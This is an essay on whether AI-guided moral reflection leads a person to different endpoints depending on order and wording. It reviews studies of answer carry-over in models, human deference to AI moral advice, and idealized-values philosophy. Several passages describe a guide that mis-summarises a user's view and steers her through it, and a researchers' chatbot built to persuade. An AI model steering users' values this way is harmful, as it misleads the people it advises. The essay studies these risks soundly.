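A language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. He wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Asking every pair of questions about the same subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs.

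For each pair, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, and then measured how likely it was to answer yes to the second. Nothing else in the conversation changed. He calls the difference the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of a second yes after "Yes" − log-odds of a second yes after "No"

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If a model had a 60% chance of answering yes after a first "Yes" and a 40% chance after a first "No", the coupling would be 0.41 − (−0.41), or about 0.81. A coupling of zero would mean the first answer made no difference.

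Armstrong traced the effect to the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes text. Answering "Yes" instead of "No" shifted this state in a direction that was partly the same for every topic. When he removed the shared direction, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction left most of the coupling.

Some coupling between the two answers is reasonable, because chess is a little more likely to be physically demanding if it is a sport. But carry-over is not simply a tendency to be consistent, because the direction in which the first answer shifted the second varied between questions and between models. In one model, changing the background instructions reversed the effect of the earlier answer.

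Most of the questions were not moral, and the answers were single words. Wang and Koch provide some evidence from moral dilemmas, where they found that models were more influenced by a view when it appeared as their own earlier answer.

Together these results suggest how an early summary could affect a whole session, although neither study tested summaries. Suppose the guide writes that Ana "doesn't think distance matters" when she had only said she wasn't sure. That sentence stays in the conversation, and the guide may then look for conflicts with it, propose principles that fit it and repeat it in the next summary. By the third summary, Ana may falsely remember saying it. If she corrects the guide at once, the correction also stays in the conversation, but the guide's earlier sentence may still have some influence.

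New reasons can have more influence than carry-over from earlier turns. In the multi-turn conversations at Google DeepMind, the models replied to the first reason before they received the second, yet the second still had more influence on average. A mistaken summary is probably most harmful when nothing later in the session bears directly on it.

### How far people follow AI moral advice

The guide's influence on the endpoint also depends on whether people accept its suggestions. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues showed people pre-written AI advice about trolley-style dilemmas, and people's judgments moved towards the advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigates whether this also happens with everyday problems, and why.

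Their first study had 189 participants, who judged six conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell online for $300. Participants read four sentences of advice favouring one side, then marked their own view on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. The supposed author made no detectable difference, although participants considered the human more reliable.

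In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma, talked to an AI and then answered again after reading its advice. For half of them, the AI had first given absurd answers to other questions. It told one participant who wanted help with a group project to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this AI much lower than one that had given sensible answers, but its advice about the dilemma changed their answers about as much.

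The third study, with 663 participants, tested whether reasons matter. All the advice was selfish, but it came with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The advice without reasons restated the dilemma to match the others in length.

| Advice | Average change in participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards the advice |
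| No reasons | About 7 points towards the advice |
| Ridiculous reasons | About 7 points away from the advice |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. The figure for good reasons is an estimate from the combined average of the first two groups. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as its advice seems good enough. They report that a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues also found that justifying advice did not make it more persuasive.

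Alternatively, participants given a recommendation without reasons may have weighed reasons they thought of themselves, since the extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell the laptop online. Testing a dilemma with less obvious reasons would help to separate the two explanations.

The distinction matters for path dependence. If Ana changes her mind because a reason convinces her, her own standards have played at least some part in the change. If she defers, she may accept whichever repair the guide recommends, and a different recommendation would have led her to a different view.

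An effect of 7 points changes someone's side only if they were already near the middle, and participants in the third study started about 25 points on the altruistic side. One piece of advice would leave most people on the same side. But a guide deals mainly with conflicts the person is unsure about, and it makes many suggestions in a session. The researchers measured answers immediately after the advice, so their results don't show whether the changes would last.

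### When the guide and the person influence each other

If a person and the guide each move towards the other's view, the endpoint depends on which of them moves more. Suppose Ana rates the demanding principle of aid at 20 out of 100 and the guide rates it at 80. After each exchange, Ana closes 20% of the gap between their ratings, and the guide closes 5%.

She always moves four times as far as the guide, so she covers four-fifths of the original gap of 60 points. They meet at 68. In general, if u and g are the person's and the guide's starting ratings, and a and b are the shares of the gap that each closes per round, they approach

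(b × u + a × g) ÷ (a + b)

Suppose the guide had started at 40, because it was a different model or had considered the same reasons in another order. Ana would then have ended at 36, still opposed to the demanding principle instead of coming to favour it, even though her initial view and her willingness to listen were the same.

Real conversations introduce new reasons, and people don't keep moving by a fixed percentage, but the example still illustrates a risk. Ana may take her eventual agreement with the guide as confirmation of her view. But they agree because they influenced each other, so their agreement gives her little independent evidence that the view is right.

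### The anchoring problem

A personalised adviser works from the user's own values, but it can still steer the user because it has to choose which version of them to follow. Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the user as they are now and one of who they would like to become. The adviser gives advice meant to close the gap between the two.

Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian who has said she wants to give up meat again. A host offers her a meat dish, the adviser reminds her of this aim, and she replies that she doesn't identify with it. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be denying it because the food is tempting.

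If she says she never held the value, this suggests a misunderstanding, while saying she no longer holds it suggests a change. But someone making excuses could say either. Lang calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with, which may block real moral development. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the user says now, so it may indulge every passing mood.

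Dropping anchor makes the endpoint depend heavily on the starting point, as a very large weight on faithfulness does in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, while chasing the horizon makes it depend on the most recent conversation. Dropping anchor doesn't remove path dependence, because the adviser has to learn the user's initial values somehow, perhaps through an interview, and the order and wording of its questions may affect the answers. If Ana's interview began with the pond, the adviser could preserve a commitment that she would never have expressed if the interview had begun with the holiday.

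### Whether reasoning together solves the problem

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons before the adviser changes its model of the user's values. He proposes three norms. First, a person who held a value before should still hold it unless something has changed. Second, both sides must justify their claims, though the user only has to justify the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. Third, a sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with a clear motive. By default, the adviser supports the outlook the user has endorsed on reflection, but the user can challenge this.

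The vegetarian's adviser might therefore ask what has changed since she set her goal, and how she felt when it reminded her. Feeling that she was betraying herself would suggest temptation, while feeling estranged from the old goal would suggest a real change. Lang doesn't regard such feelings as conclusive. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he believes this is wrong. An adviser that treated Huck's guilt as proof of temptation would have supported that mistaken belief.

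Co-reasoning is better than either simple policy at separating changes that have reasons behind them from changes that don't, but it doesn't ensure a single endpoint. Suppose that Ana's reasons support the demanding and lenient principles about equally. After a pond-first session, the adviser records the demanding principle as her considered view, and a change to the lenient one then needs special justification. After a holiday-first session, a change to the demanding principle needs that justification instead. This fair-sounding rule would protect whichever view she reached first. Only a reason strong enough to justify switching to one principle, or keeping it, after either session would lead her to the same endpoint both ways.

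The adviser may also treat the two changes differently. Lang recommends suspicion when someone moves from "I find this too hard to live by" to "this theory demands too much". This is sensible because people make excuses, but objecting that a principle demands too much can also be a good moral argument. If Ana started with the demanding principle, a suspicious adviser could wrongly treat her best reason for abandoning it as weakness of will.

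Co-reasoning also relies on the adviser to judge fairly whether a change has enough support, and on the user to notice when it doesn't. The experiments on models and on human participants give some reason to doubt both. Lang recognises part of this risk, which he calls the interference problem. A user who trusts the adviser may accept a false description of her values and start to live by it. He recommends that advisers influence people as little as possible by default. He also points out that advertisers, friends and families already influence our values, often without our consent. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI influence is uniquely bad, but it doesn't show which of Ana's possible endpoints reflects her own values.

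Some of Lang's own premises suggest that there may be no single answer for an adviser to find. Drawing on the philosopher Agnes Callard, he holds that deliberation can't settle certain conflicts between a person's values, and that the person has to decide. An adviser can explain such a choice to Ana and make sure she makes it herself. But if her existing values don't settle the matter, she could reasonably decide differently in different sessions.

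## How to test for path dependence and reduce it

So far, Ana has reached different endpoints only in invented examples. To find out whether a real guide would lead her to more than one, a developer has to run the reflection several times from the same starting views, using a different route each time, and compare the endpoints.

### A test that changes one thing

Suppose the developer wants to know whether it matters that the pond comes before the holiday.

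1. Fix the initial commitments. The developer records what Ana accepts, how confident she is in each claim, and where she has no view. Every run starts from this record. It may be slightly wrong, but a mistake that all the runs share can't by itself explain why they end differently.

2. Vary one factor. Half the runs open with the pond and half with the holiday, while the model, its instructions and the wording stay the same. Other tests can vary the wording, the first conflict or the model.

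3. Run each session to a stopping point chosen in advance. A session might end once Ana has judged ten new cases and reconsidered every claim she dropped, all without changing her mind. With a time limit instead, two routes could differ only because one is slower.

4. Compare the endpoints.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when two factors are combined. Tennant and colleagues ran every combination of their factors in the Google DeepMind conversations, so they could see that order had a significant average effect only when the reasons came in separate turns. The number of combinations grows quickly, and four factors with two settings each already make 16 versions of a session.

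The easiest way to compare finished runs is by their verdicts on cases that none of the sessions used. The developer can give every run the same 40 cases, in random order, and score the answers with a similarity measure like Freivogel's. Comparing verdicts avoids treating two wordings of one principle as two endpoints.

But matching verdicts can come from different principles, which may lead to different verdicts on a forty-first case. The same principle can also rest on different reasons. After one session, Ana might limit her duty of aid to people nearby because she thinks nearness creates obligations. After another, she might accept the same limit because she doubts that distant charities work. If she then heard of a distant charity with an excellent record, she would have reason to reconsider the limit only in the second case. The person comparing the principles and reasons should not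 know which route produced them.

### Runs with nothing changed

Because a language model's replies vary by chance, the developer also needs to repeat each version of the session unchanged.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how large this variation can be. It tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. But 4–13% of verdicts also changed when the models were given the same dilemma again unedited, so the edits may have had little or no effect. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is hard to attribute to chance. The format of the request mattered even more. Different structured prompts, such as one asking for the explanation before the verdict, produced the same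 verdict only 67.6% of the time.

Comparing sessions run in different orders with unchanged runs of only one order can misstate the effect of order, because sessions in the other order may vary more among themselves. Suppose 10% of pond-first sessions and 30% of holiday-first sessions end with the lenient principle of aid, and the rest end with the demanding one. Two pond-first sessions will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), while a pond-first session and a holiday-first session will differ 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The extra 16 points don't measure the effect of order, since two holiday-first sessions will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is more often than the mixed pair.

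A better test compares the shares directly, 10% against 30%. By the standard calculation, the developer needs about 60 runs of each order for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### How many runs reveal a second endpoint

Sometimes the developer only wants to know whether a second endpoint exists. If each run reaches it with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs does so is

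1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of runs reach a particular endpoint, ten independent runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of reaching it at least once. The developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance, since ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4.

| Share of runs that reach the second endpoint | Chance that ten runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 94% | 11 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
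| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

By the same formula, if ten runs all end in the same place, the developer can be 95% confident only that less than about 26% of runs would end anywhere else.

The calculation assumes independent runs, so each must begin in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. Suppose the developer saves time by running the first five minutes once and continuing from there ten times. If a summary in those five minutes settled the outcome, all ten runs will agree, even though a different opening might have led to a different outcome.

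### Why Ana can't repeat her own session

Ana can't take the test herself, because the first session changes her. She remembers the cases and what she concluded, and may want to stay consistent. Even if she forgets the details, her views may have changed.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to raise low ratings and lower high ones. The low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 just after the conversation and stood at 4.7 about two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle, but the researchers report checks that rule this out as the explanation. A guide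 that isn't trying to persuade people might have a weaker effect. Still, waiting two weeks between conversations does not guarantee that the effect of the first will be gone.

The developer could instead randomly assign people to one of the two orders. With enough people, the groups will have similar initial commitments on average, so a difference between their endpoints must come from the order. But this comparison reveals little about any one person, because opposite effects on different people cancel out, as in the car experiment. If 60% of the pond-first group and 40% of the holiday-first group end with the demanding principle, the order may have mattered for anywhere from 20% of people to all of them.

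A second option is for the same people to do both sessions, months apart. One group starts with the pond-first session, an equal group starts with the holiday-first one, and a third group does the same session twice to show how much views change anyway. If the people who switch orders change their views more than those who repeat a session, the order probably matters. If they don't, memory of the first session may have kept their views from changing. A long gap weakens that memory but leaves more time for news, friends and personal experience to change their views.

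The third option is for a language model to play Ana. The developer gives it the record of her commitments and lets it answer the guide. This is the only substitute that starts every run from exactly the same place, and the developer can run it hundreds of times. But the model may not respond as Ana would. It might follow whichever reason came last, although Ana wouldn't. It might also rely on a stereotype of people with her views, and so reach one endpoint every time when she could have reached several.

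The developer can check the simulation by withholding some of Ana's real answers and seeing whether the simulation predicts them. A better check is to simulate every participant in a randomized study and compare the average effect of order on the simulations with its average effect on the participants. Passing both checks would make the simulation more credible, but predicting Ana's current answers is easier than predicting how she would revise them.

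### Studies of people

Two searches of the preprint site arXiv found no study that took people through complete AI-guided moral reflection by different routes and compared their endpoints. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three ways of preparing for a three-person online discussion of a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

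A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had reflected unaided (d = 0.27) or watched the video (d = 0.31). The chatbot users changed their minds after reflecting, while the others did so after the discussion.

This doesn't show that the three preparations led to different settled views. Seven minutes is short for a complete reflection, and members of a group influence each other, so their final opinions aren't independent. But a researcher could adapt the design to assign each person to one of two question orders, leave out the discussion, and continue until people's views settle.

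Two other studies come less close to testing for path dependence. *Reflecti-Mate (2026)* compares two versions of a reflection chatbot, one of which tracked how each user was reflecting and chose whether to broaden or deepen the conversation. Each participant brought a different personal decision, so their conclusions can't be compared on a common question. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle (2025)*, AI teammates with different personas joined group discussions of moral questions. The AI teammates enriched the structure of people's justifications but did not necessarily change their direction.

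### Remedies for order and wording

If a test reveals path dependence, the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is the order of cases, the obvious remedy is to randomize the order for each user, so that a designer's preferred order can't push all users the same way. This helps Ana less, because her endpoint still depends on the order, which is now random.

A guide can do more about its own sensitivity to order. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model compare pairs of arguments in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. A guide could compare two repairs the same way and tell Ana when it has no stable preference.

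They also tested the method on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. A large model's preference changed with the order of the arguments in 17% of pairs that people rated about equally, but in only 3% of pairs where people strongly preferred one argument. For this model, a changed preference usually meant the arguments were close in quality, so calling it a tie was reasonable. A smaller model's preference changed in 35% and 23% of these pairs, respectively, so many of its ties came from its own limitations.

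If the first conflict has too much influence, the guide can show all the related conflicts together. In the promise example, Ana would see at once that her principle conflicts with both cases, and could compare keeping the principle with keeping the two cases. The guide only needs to group conflicts that share a claim, directly or through a chain of other conflicts, because repairs in one group don't affect the others unless they change Ana's confidence in claims elsewhere. Ten separate conflicts between pairs of claims, if shown together, would give her 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of repairs, too many to compare at once. The guide can't show her conflicts it hasn't noticed.

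The guide can address framing effects by putting both descriptions side by side, such as "200 of the 600 will live" and "400 of the 600 will die", and asking Ana whether any difference between them matters. Asking about each description separately works less well, because the first answer can influence the second. If her answer still changes with the wording, the guide should record that she is unsure and not build a principle on either answer.

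Reconsidering dropped claims can undo the effect of the order of repairs, but it fails when Ana has become more confident in the surviving claims merely because they survived. A guide could log her original confidence in each claim and every new reason she finds. At the end, she would rate the claims again using the log, and an increase in confidence would stand if she could point to a new reason for it. This doesn't remove every effect of order, since the order may have determined which reasons occurred to her.

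### Broader search and coherence optimization

Some endpoints exist only because the search was too narrow, as in Freivogel and Cacean's local models. A guide can suggest several changes at once, or return to an earlier point in the session and try another branch. This can lead Ana out of a poor endpoint, but it won't reduce the number of equally good endpoints and may reveal more of them.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, describe a broad search of this kind for language models. They consider a set of questions with one answer to each, and measure how well the answers fit together by how probable the whole set is according to a pretrained model:

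coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

A coherent set is also easy to compress, since each answer helps to predict the others. Qiu and colleagues treat reflective equilibrium as a possible end state of the search for the most coherent set. Their score resembles systematicity in the earlier formal model, but it has no separate term for faithfulness to a person's initial commitments. The pretrained model determines which views fit together, so the most coherent set could be far from anything Ana believes. A developer searching for her equilibrium would need a model that represented her own sense of which views fit together.

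The search procedure, Gibbs sampling, repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it given the current answers to the others. Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. Four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, have a probability of about 0.175 each. Mayonnaise on only one is very unlikely. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, even though mayonnaise isn't the most probable choice for either food separately.

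The procedure keeps moving between sets of answers instead of settling on this pair. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other, the share of time it spends on each set approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting answers. This value is proportional to the set's probability raised to a power β, which the developer chooses. With β = 1, the sampler spends 30% of its time on mayonnaise for both. With β = 4, it spends about 69%, and the share approaches 100% as β grows further. If two sets tied for the highest probability, the sampler would divide its time equally between them.

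A higher β also makes the sampler more likely to get stuck. To switch from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both, it must pass through an unlikely pair with mayonnaise on only one. If each of those pairs has a probability of 0.001, the switch takes about 700 steps on average with β = 1 and about 3.7 billion with β = 4. In any session of realistic length, the result with β = 4 would depend almost entirely on where the sampler started. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that very high values of β slow the search, and don't claim that it will find the best set in a reasonable time.

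The proof also assumes that the probability of a set doesn't depend on the order in which the model is asked the questions, which excludes the kind of order effect that Ana's developer is testing for. This assumption holds for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only approximately for real language models, and Qiu and colleagues say that nobody has established how large the error can be. Their procedure is useful for exploring coherent positions, but they leave open whether there is a single best equilibrium.

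Even a stable result may be worse than what it replaced. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds of sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". The example shows how a search for coherence can spread the style of a few answers to all the rest, although Qiu and colleagues call it lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

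### When every run agrees

Suppose a guide never mentions that Ana could deny that the pond and the holiday are alike. All 29 of her simulated runs might then end with the demanding principle, whichever case came first. The developer would learn that the guide rarely leads her anywhere else, but not where she would end up if someone mentioned that option, because every run omits it.

Training a guide to give consistent answers doesn't solve this problem. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments the model itself judged better. Afterwards, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, and it accepted users' framing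 of their problems slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

The untrained model became even more consistent when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in its instructions. Its verdicts then changed with the order in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. A developer who tested only for order effects would have chosen this version.

Using several guides helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three guides had a 50% chance of omitting the repair Ana needs, and the omissions were independent, all three would omit it only 12.5% of the time. If the guides had learned from much the same text, they would tend to omit it together, and all three could omit it close to 50% of the time. Guides from different companies may still share much of their training data, so the developer should also ask people to read Ana's record and suggest repairs.

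The developer can also tell one guide where the others ended and ask it to find an acceptable route from Ana's initial commitments to a different endpoint. This guide has an incentive to press her, so someone else should check that each step follows the same rules as the ordinary sessions. If every step passes and Ana accepts them all, she has a second endpoint that repeated runs of the original guide might never have reached.

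## Whether a path-dependent endpoint can be a person's idealized values

Suppose a developer tests Ana's guide thoroughly and finds two endpoints, the demanding principle of aid after the pond-first session and the lenient one after the holiday-first session. Nobody can find a mistake on either route. The assistant that donates Ana's money could then act on either of two sets of values. Whether either set can count as hers depends on what idealized values are, and philosophers have proposed several definitions.

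### Defining values by ideal conditions

Most of the definitions combine two intuitions that Loeb (1995) distinguishes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. The first is that something can be good for a person only if it could motivate them. The second is that people's fully informed motives are better than their uninformed ones. Together they suggest that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew enough.

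In 1979 Richard Brandt turned this idea into a kind of therapy. A person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, and the desires that survive are rational. Brandt limited the facts to those accepted by the science of the day or supported by public evidence, and he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change the desire. He also wanted the test to stay close to real psychology. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him calling a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". The test therefore describes a causal process in the person's mind, and the order in which the facts come up can affect it.

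Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why one is needed, using the example of an uneducated labourer. If he had learned mathematics and experienced the joy of proving theorems, he might want to spend his life on them, but that desire has little bearing on what is good for him as he is. Railton instead asks what the fully informed person, free of errors of reasoning, would want his actual self to want. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

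David Lewis proposed in 1989 that a value is whatever we would want to want if we had imagined it as fully as possible. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. For Smith, being fully rational means having true beliefs about the relevant facts and making one's desires more coherent and unified, a process he modelled on the search for reflective equilibrium.

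| Theory | What it idealizes | How much agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Exposure to the available facts | Each desire either survives or doesn't, but people may differ |
| Railton | Information, and reasoning about means to ends | One adviser's verdict for each person |
| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance | Agreement among whoever "we" are, which may be a small group |
| Smith | Information and the coherence of desires | All fully rational people must agree, or nobody has such reasons |

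Brandt, Railton and Lewis can all accept that Ana and Ben have different values. Smith can't, so his theory is the most threatened if reflection leads to several endpoints. But none of the four theories obviously allows for one person with two results. Rosati mentions that several lives may tie for best, but a tie is one adviser's verdict after comparing lives, whereas Ana's two advisers would each regard the other's advice as a serious mistake. Shemmer says explicitly that any reading of Railton's theory should give a determinate account of a person's good.

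### The argument from multiple endpoints

The case against treating either endpoint as Ana's idealized values has three premises.

1. A person's idealized values are what ideal reflection would lead them to value.
2. Permitted routes of ideal reflection lead to conflicting results.
3. Nothing about the person favors one of these routes over the others.
4. So no single result is the person's idealized values.

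The conclusion follows from how "would" works. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French, but they might just as well both have been Italian. On Lewis's theory of conditionals, it is therefore false that they would have been French and false that they would have been Italian. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, neither claim is definitely true or definitely false. On both theories, it isn't true that Ana would give away a third of her income on ideal reflection if she might just as well have decided to give almost nothing.

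The company behind the guide could break the symmetry by always starting with the pond. Ana would then have had the pond-first session, but only because of the company's choice. That choice can't make the demanding principle hers, so the third premise requires a fact about the person.

If the argument works, Ana has no single idealized answer for the assistant to find on any question where the routes lead to different answers, so the assistant's problem isn't ignorance. The argument doesn't apply to questions where all the routes lead to the same answer.

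### Whether ideal routes would still diverge

The experiments on order and wording are not enough to support the second premise, because ideal reflection could take years and include everything relevant. Critics of full-information theories give reasons to think some of the instability would remain even then.

Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt that a person can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, and that what the person wants can depend on which way they use. Ana might read a statistic about child deaths, watch a film about one child or imagine the child's mother. Each is accurate, and "full information" doesn't specify which she should use. If she uses them all, she has to do so in some order, and Loeb raises the problem that the order in which people acquire information may affect how they respond to it.

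Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) develops the problem for whole lives. Suppose Ana is comparing a life in which she gives away a third of her income, and gets to know some of the families it helps, with a life of concerts and travel. To judge them well, her adviser apparently has to know what it is like to live each one. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument and the replies to it, describes two ways the adviser might find out.

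A serial adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. But if she has just left families in need, she won't enjoy the concerts as Ana would have, so she never experiences what the second life would be like for Ana. An adviser who starts with the concerts has the same problem in reverse. The two advisers may give opposite advice even though both have lived both lives.

An amnesiac adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, so no life affects how the adviser experiences another. But the recovered memories include conflicting judgments, each made from within one life, and the adviser still needs a standpoint from which to weigh them.

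Rosati doubts that such a standpoint exists. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this with ice cream flavors. Someone can taste licorice and then peach without becoming a different person, so they can compare the two. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

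Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Others have tried to explain how an adviser could work. Gwern describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream flavours. In another thesis, Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Beaulieu also replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. According to Gwern, he argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate several viewpoints.

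These replies may show that Ana can have an ideal adviser, without whom she would have no idealized values of this kind. But the second premise of the argument from multiple endpoints is true if she can have several ideal advisers who disagree, so a defender has to show that all her possible advisers would agree. Campbell hopes that they would, but a rough ranking doesn't help if two advisers rank the same lives in opposite orders.

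Requiring less than full information would probably make path dependence worse, because if Ana can absorb only so much, what she learns early on will affect what she has room for later. A weaker requirement might still answer other objections. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) also thinks a more modest condition might escape Sobel's complaint that full information removes the limitations that shape our ability to value things.

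### What better conditions would remove

Some differences between Ana's endpoints would disappear under better conditions, because they come from errors or from stopping too soon.

| Cause of the difference | Effect of better conditions |
|---|---|
| One route missed a relevant fact | Disappears with full information |
| One endpoint contains an unnoticed contradiction | Disappears with better reasoning |
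| The search was too narrow to find a better state | Disappears with a wider search |
| A claim gained confidence merely by surviving a conflict | Disappears if Ana stops counting the same support twice |
| The reasons on each side are about equally strong | Remains |
| Experience has changed what Ana cares about | Remains, and may grow as she has more experiences |

Shemmer's example of a religious conversion shows why the last two causes are so hard to remove. A man's fully informed self converts, but another version of him could have had the same information and not converted, without either of them making a mistake. People can learn from facts how to get what they want, but if David Hume was right, they can't learn from facts alone what to want for its own sake. Someone who accepts this has little reason to expect more facts to settle how Ana should weigh strangers against her own projects.

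David Enoch's objection to idealization, which Gwern quotes, uses the example of a watch with a flat battery. People replace the battery because the watch shows the wrong time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, they wouldn't have this reason to replace the battery. According to the theories in the table, something is valuable for Ana because she would value it on reflection. So when her two endpoints disagree, there is no independent fact to show which one is wrong.

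A moral realist can avoid this problem by rejecting the first premise as an account of what is valuable. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's reflection, at most one of Ana's conflicting endpoints is right about how much she must give, even if nobody can tell which. But the demanding principle would then matter because it was true, and the argument would still apply to the separate question of whether Ana herself would value it.

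Nobody has observed ideal reflection, so the second premise remains a conjecture. It seems likely to hold for questions such as how much to give, where strong considerations compete and experience affects how strong they seem. The premise seems much less likely to hold for the question of whether Ana may torture someone for fun.

### Whether the person's own standards select a route

An obvious reply to the third premise, that nothing about Ana favors one route, is that her own standards do. She may want to think about hard questions when rested, to hear the best case against her view and never to be flattered. These standards exclude many routes. Beaulieu makes a related point against Rosati, who thinks full-information theories identify people with their current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are among a person's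 motives, so these theories can take them into account.

But Ana's standards may not rule out enough routes. Suppose she thinks that reflection should start from the judgments she is surest of, which favors starting with the pond. She also thinks she should know early what a principle would require her to give up, which favors starting with the holiday. She could reflect on which standard matters more, but she would also need standards to choose a route for that reflection.

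The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this objection in an essay on the limits of idealized values. He compares the situation to a group that can't agree on a voting rule and is told to use the best rule to vote on one. Gloor quotes and builds on the essay in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*.

Ana could stop the regress by relying on the standards she has now. Those standards would then be the only part of her outlook that she couldn't correct through reflection. If she currently preferred to stop at the first comfortable view she reached, that view would have to count as ideal under the theory.

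She could instead ask which route she would endorse after reflecting. But she may endorse whichever route she took. After the pond-first session, she might say that starting with an emergency showed her what really matters. After the holiday-first session, she might say that starting with everyday life kept her from being carried away by drama. Carlsmith considers this kind of approval too easy to obtain, since even a brainwashed person may remember the brainwashing as the moment they discovered the truth.

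A better approach is to let the standards and the results correct each other. If a method Ana trusts led her to conclude that she should abandon her children, she could count this against the method. This is reflective equilibrium again, applied to ways of reflecting. It would rule out many bad routes, but it could also have more than one endpoint. So Ana's standards narrow down the routes, but there's no general reason to expect them to leave only one.

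### Choosing between endpoints

Carlsmith responds that people can't leave the matter to a hypothetical self. In the passage Gloor quotes, Carlsmith writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". He describes a friend who worried that his idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to accept that self's authority. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

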